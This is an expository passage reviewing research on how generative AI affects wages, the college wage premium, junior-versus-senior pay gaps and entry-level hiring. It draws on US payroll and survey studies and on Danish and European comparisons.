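A third question is whether AI helps beginners or replaces them. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model a workforce in which people differ in how many problems they can solve. In their model, AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable most, because it supplies answers they lack. AI that works by itself competes with them, and the most knowledgeable people gain by handling the problems it can't solve. IESE Insight's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* links this result to software agents that can work unattended for hours or days.

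| If AI mainly | College premium | Pay gap between junior and senior people in a profession |
|---|---|---|
| makes graduates more productive at everything | widens if σ is above one | little change |
| does tasks that graduates of all ages do | narrows if AI replaces graduates easily enough | little change |
| helps beginners do experts' work | narrows if people without degrees can enter the profession | narrows |
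| does beginners' work by itself | narrows if most of those beginners have degrees | widens |

### Why helping beginners may not raise their pay

In most early trials, AI helped the weakest workers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

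Two experiments with professionals also found that AI narrowed differences in performance. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave office writing tasks to people with degrees. Those who could use ChatGPT finished about 40 per cent faster, and their work was better and varied less in quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested 758 management consultants and found that AI raised the scores of the weaker half by 43 per cent and those of the stronger half by 17 per cent. But on a problem chosen because AI handled it badly, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

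All the writers and consultants had degrees, so their results concern inequality among graduates rather than the college premium. The trials also measured output, and pay need not rise with output. Suppose a call centre employs ten beginners who each handle 20 calls a day and ten experts who each handle 30. With AI, the beginners handle 27 and the experts 31. If customers still make about 500 calls a day, the firm can manage with the ten experts and seven beginners, so three beginners could lose their jobs because AI made the staff more productive.

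Even if the firm keeps everyone, pay can fall for beginners and experts alike, because AI makes the job easier to learn and so more people can apply for it. Inventory clerks' pay fell this way when computers took over the harder part of their work.

Pay can also change differently in two occupations with equal productivity gains. Suppose AI lets accountants and programmers both do 20% more work per hour. Companies file the same number of tax returns, so they need about 17% fewer hours from accountants. Software gets cheaper and customers order 50% more of it, so companies need 25% more hours from programmers. Programmers' pay will tend to rise relative to accountants'.

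### How far the college premium has fallen

The American college wage premium was roughly flat for years before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín report that the premium, measured against all workers without a degree, fell from 62.6 log points in 2022 to 57.5 in 2026. Graduates went from earning 87 per cent more than other workers to 78 per cent more, about where the premium stood in the mid-1990s.

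The College Investor's *The College Wage Premium Just Fell To Its Mid-1990s Level* (2026) adds that, in the study, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2 per cent after inflation between 2022 and 2026, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3 per cent. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from gains by people without degrees. AI could have caused those gains only indirectly, for instance by making graduates' work cheaper and other work relatively scarce. A shortage of workers in low-paid service jobs, or higher minimum wages, would be a simpler explanation.

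Azar and his co-authors also apply the two-skill model to the figures and conclude that relative demand for graduates fell in every year from 2022 to 2026, the only such run in a series that goes back to 1914. The reliability of this conclusion depends on σ. Suppose the relative supply of graduates grew by 2 per cent a year. With σ at 1.6, that growth alone would lower the premium by 5 log points in four years, so demand need not have fallen. With σ at 4, it would lower the premium by 2 log points, and falling demand would have to explain the other 3. Either way, demand is no longer growing as it did in the 1980s and 1990s.

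The estimate of AI's share of the fall in the graduate wage premium uses an index of how far a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can do or speed up the tasks in each occupation. The index runs from zero to one. In 2022 it averaged 0.473 for graduates' occupations and 0.302 for other workers', a difference of 0.171. By 2026, moving from no exposure to full exposure was associated with wages 8.6 log points lower. Multiplying this by the 0.171 difference gives about 1.5 log points, or roughly 28 per cent of the fall in the premium.

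They describe this calculation as non-causal, and it could be wrong in either direction. It attributes to AI every difference in wage growth that lines up with exposure, including any effect of higher interest rates or of technology firms cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. But it leaves out effects beyond the exposed occupations. If a graduate who can't find work as an analyst takes a job in sales, for example, the calculation omits any effect of the added competition on sales pay.

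In the model of Hassan and colleagues, the premium was already reversing as computer-era technologies aged, but too slowly to explain much of a 5-point fall in four years. Under their theory, demand for graduates should rise if AI is another wave of new technology. So far the premium has fallen instead, perhaps because people can use a chatbot without much training.

### Pay inside the jobs that AI can do

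The fall in the premium is a single national trend that many things could have caused. Comparing occupations gives a better idea of AI's part, since the occupations where AI is of little help show what would have happened without it.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared occupations with little exposure to generative AI (the 10th percentile) and those with a lot (the 90th) within finance, information, professional services and similar industries. In government survey data, median hourly pay in the more exposed occupations was 4.9 per cent lower by 2025 than if it had kept pace with pay in the less exposed ones. By mid-2026 the shortfall was 8.7 per cent in advertised wages and 10.8 per cent in the starting pay of new jobs. They found no clear change in total employment.

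The loss was about 7.5 per cent in junior positions and 3.2 per cent in mid-level positions, with no measurable loss in senior ones. People over 40 in junior positions also lost out, so rank mattered more than age. This pattern fits the last row of the table, in which AI does beginners' work but not experts' work.

The annual rate at which exposed workers moved straight to another employer also fell by 2.8 percentage points, or more than a quarter, and their decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. Azar and colleagues infer that employers gained power over wages in these occupations. This is another reason productivity gains may not reach the workers who make them, since a firm can keep the gain when its staff have nowhere better to go.

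The comparison controls for remote work and for shocks to particular industries or firms. The starting-pay figures are the weakest because the data provider partly estimates them from job titles, location and similar information. Advertised wages and the government survey do not have this problem, and both point the same way.

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) asked whether AI has changed the reward for schooling. They used 655,919 American survey records from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, such as lawyers, software developers and financial managers, with the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers.

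An extra year of schooling raised pay by 7.5 log points in the exposed occupations before ChatGPT and by 6.9 afterwards. In the other group, it stayed at 1.7. Allowing for other influences, the return to a year of schooling fell by an estimated 0.55 log points in the exposed occupations relative to the other group. For two people in the same exposed occupation whose schooling differs by four years, that narrows the pay gap by about 2 log points.

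They suggest that schools mostly teach knowledge that people can write down, and AI now supplies much of that knowledge cheaply. Judgement learned through practice is harder to copy, so it should become more valuable, except where it consists of routines that AI has made obsolete. The estimated returns to experience fit this explanation. In exposed occupations, an extra year of experience became worth 0.26 log points more to someone three years out of education and 0.12 points less to someone twenty-five years out, while its value barely changed for someone fifteen years out. Added up year by year, these changes lowered a newcomer's pay by almost 3 log points relative to that of a colleague with eighteen years' experience, so beginners did not catch up in pay even if AI raised their output.

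The schooling result depends on how very high pay is measured. The survey does not report the exact earnings of top earners, who make up 11.5 per cent of workers in the exposed occupations and 0.7 per cent in the others. It recorded them all at a fixed cap until April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, when it began to record a monthly average of top earners' pay instead. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat each of these workers as earning at least a certain amount and estimate the rest. If they use the recorded figures without adjustment, the fall in the reward for schooling shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09 log points. They argue that this is because the new rule gives all top earners in a month the same pay, which erases any difference between those with more and less schooling. When they apply the old cap to the whole period, the fall is 0.53 log points.

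That reply is mostly convincing, but other findings are harder to explain. The effect was largest in the first year, when few firms could have reorganised around AI, and it has not grown steadily since. Comparing the two least exposed quarters of occupations also shows a fall of similar size, although that trend began before ChatGPT. A 2026 working paper by Absawy uses the same survey but finds that the education premium rose. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suspect that this rise reflects the new rule for top earners, which increased graduates' recorded pay. If they are right, the rule cannot explain the fall in the national premium, because it would have raised the premium.

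*High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) found that pay had grown faster in occupations more exposed to AI, regardless of the skill level they required.

### Fewer first jobs

Firms can respond to AI by hiring fewer people instead of paying less. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

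Firms mostly reduced employment by hiring fewer young people, and few dismissed staff. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do whole tasks, while employment held steady or rose where they use it to help with tasks. This distinction is based on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The difference in employment is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or the end of remote work would not divide occupations along these lines.

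Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

They also found that base pay hardly adjusted, which is hard to reconcile with the wage losses in junior jobs that Azar and colleagues report. This may be because payroll data cover everyone in a job, including existing employees, whose pay firms seldom cut, while job advertisements cover only offers to new hires. But pay for workers aged 22 to 25 largely reflects recent offers, so this could explain only part of the difference.

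If firms are hiring fewer young graduates, the college premium understates how much graduates have lost. Beginners earn less than other graduates, so when fewer of them find work, the average pay of graduates with jobs rises.

The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks the study strengthens the case that AI played a role, but that the technology industry's hiring correction after the pandemic did too.

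Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign in unemployment figures that AI had hurt recent graduates. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with bachelor's degrees in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. This group's unemployment rate was no higher than the summer peak of earlier years and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that wider measure did not jump in 2026 either. Unemployment was somewhat higher where remote work was common, which suggests that some of the apparent effect of AI on office jobs has another cause.

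These findings conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so she does not appear in Fairlie and Wu's figures, but the Census Bureau's figures include her loss of earnings. A household survey also reaches few people of this age in any month, so it could miss a moderate rise in unemployment. It would be unlikely to miss a collapse in employment, and the payroll data do not show one either.

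Fewer entry-level jobs now could widen pay gaps later. Junior staff learn by doing the drafting and basic analysis that AI now does. Sampsa Samila, a management professor quoted in IESE Insight, asks where experts will come from. If firms stop training junior staff, experienced people will be scarcer in ten years and their pay will rise.

### What Europe's experience suggests

Most of this evidence is American. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed workers in eleven exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many used chatbots, and their tasks had changed, but their earnings and hours had not. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent.

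The Danish study found no change in pay or hours, so wage bargaining, which might have delayed a change in pay, doesn't seem to explain the result. The method matters more. The Danish study compares people and workplaces that took up chatbots with those that did not, while the American studies compare whole occupations. If AI lowers the pay of every translator, including those who never use it, a comparison of users with non-users will show no effect. Krueger's estimate of the wage premium for using a computer had the same weakness. The Danish surveys also date from before AI could do long tasks by itself.

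European wage-setting rules mostly support the wages of the lowest-paid workers, so they would do little for graduates whose work AI takes over. Strict dismissal rules protect people who already have jobs, so German firms would probably respond to AI by cutting their hiring of young graduates even more than American firms have.

A falling graduate premium in Europe would not be enough to implicate AI either. In the Netherlands, Italy and France, the premium was already lower after 2006 than in the previous decade, long before ChatGPT. Germany would be a better test because its premium over non-graduates held steady between those two periods, so a fall there after 2022 could not simply continue an old trend.
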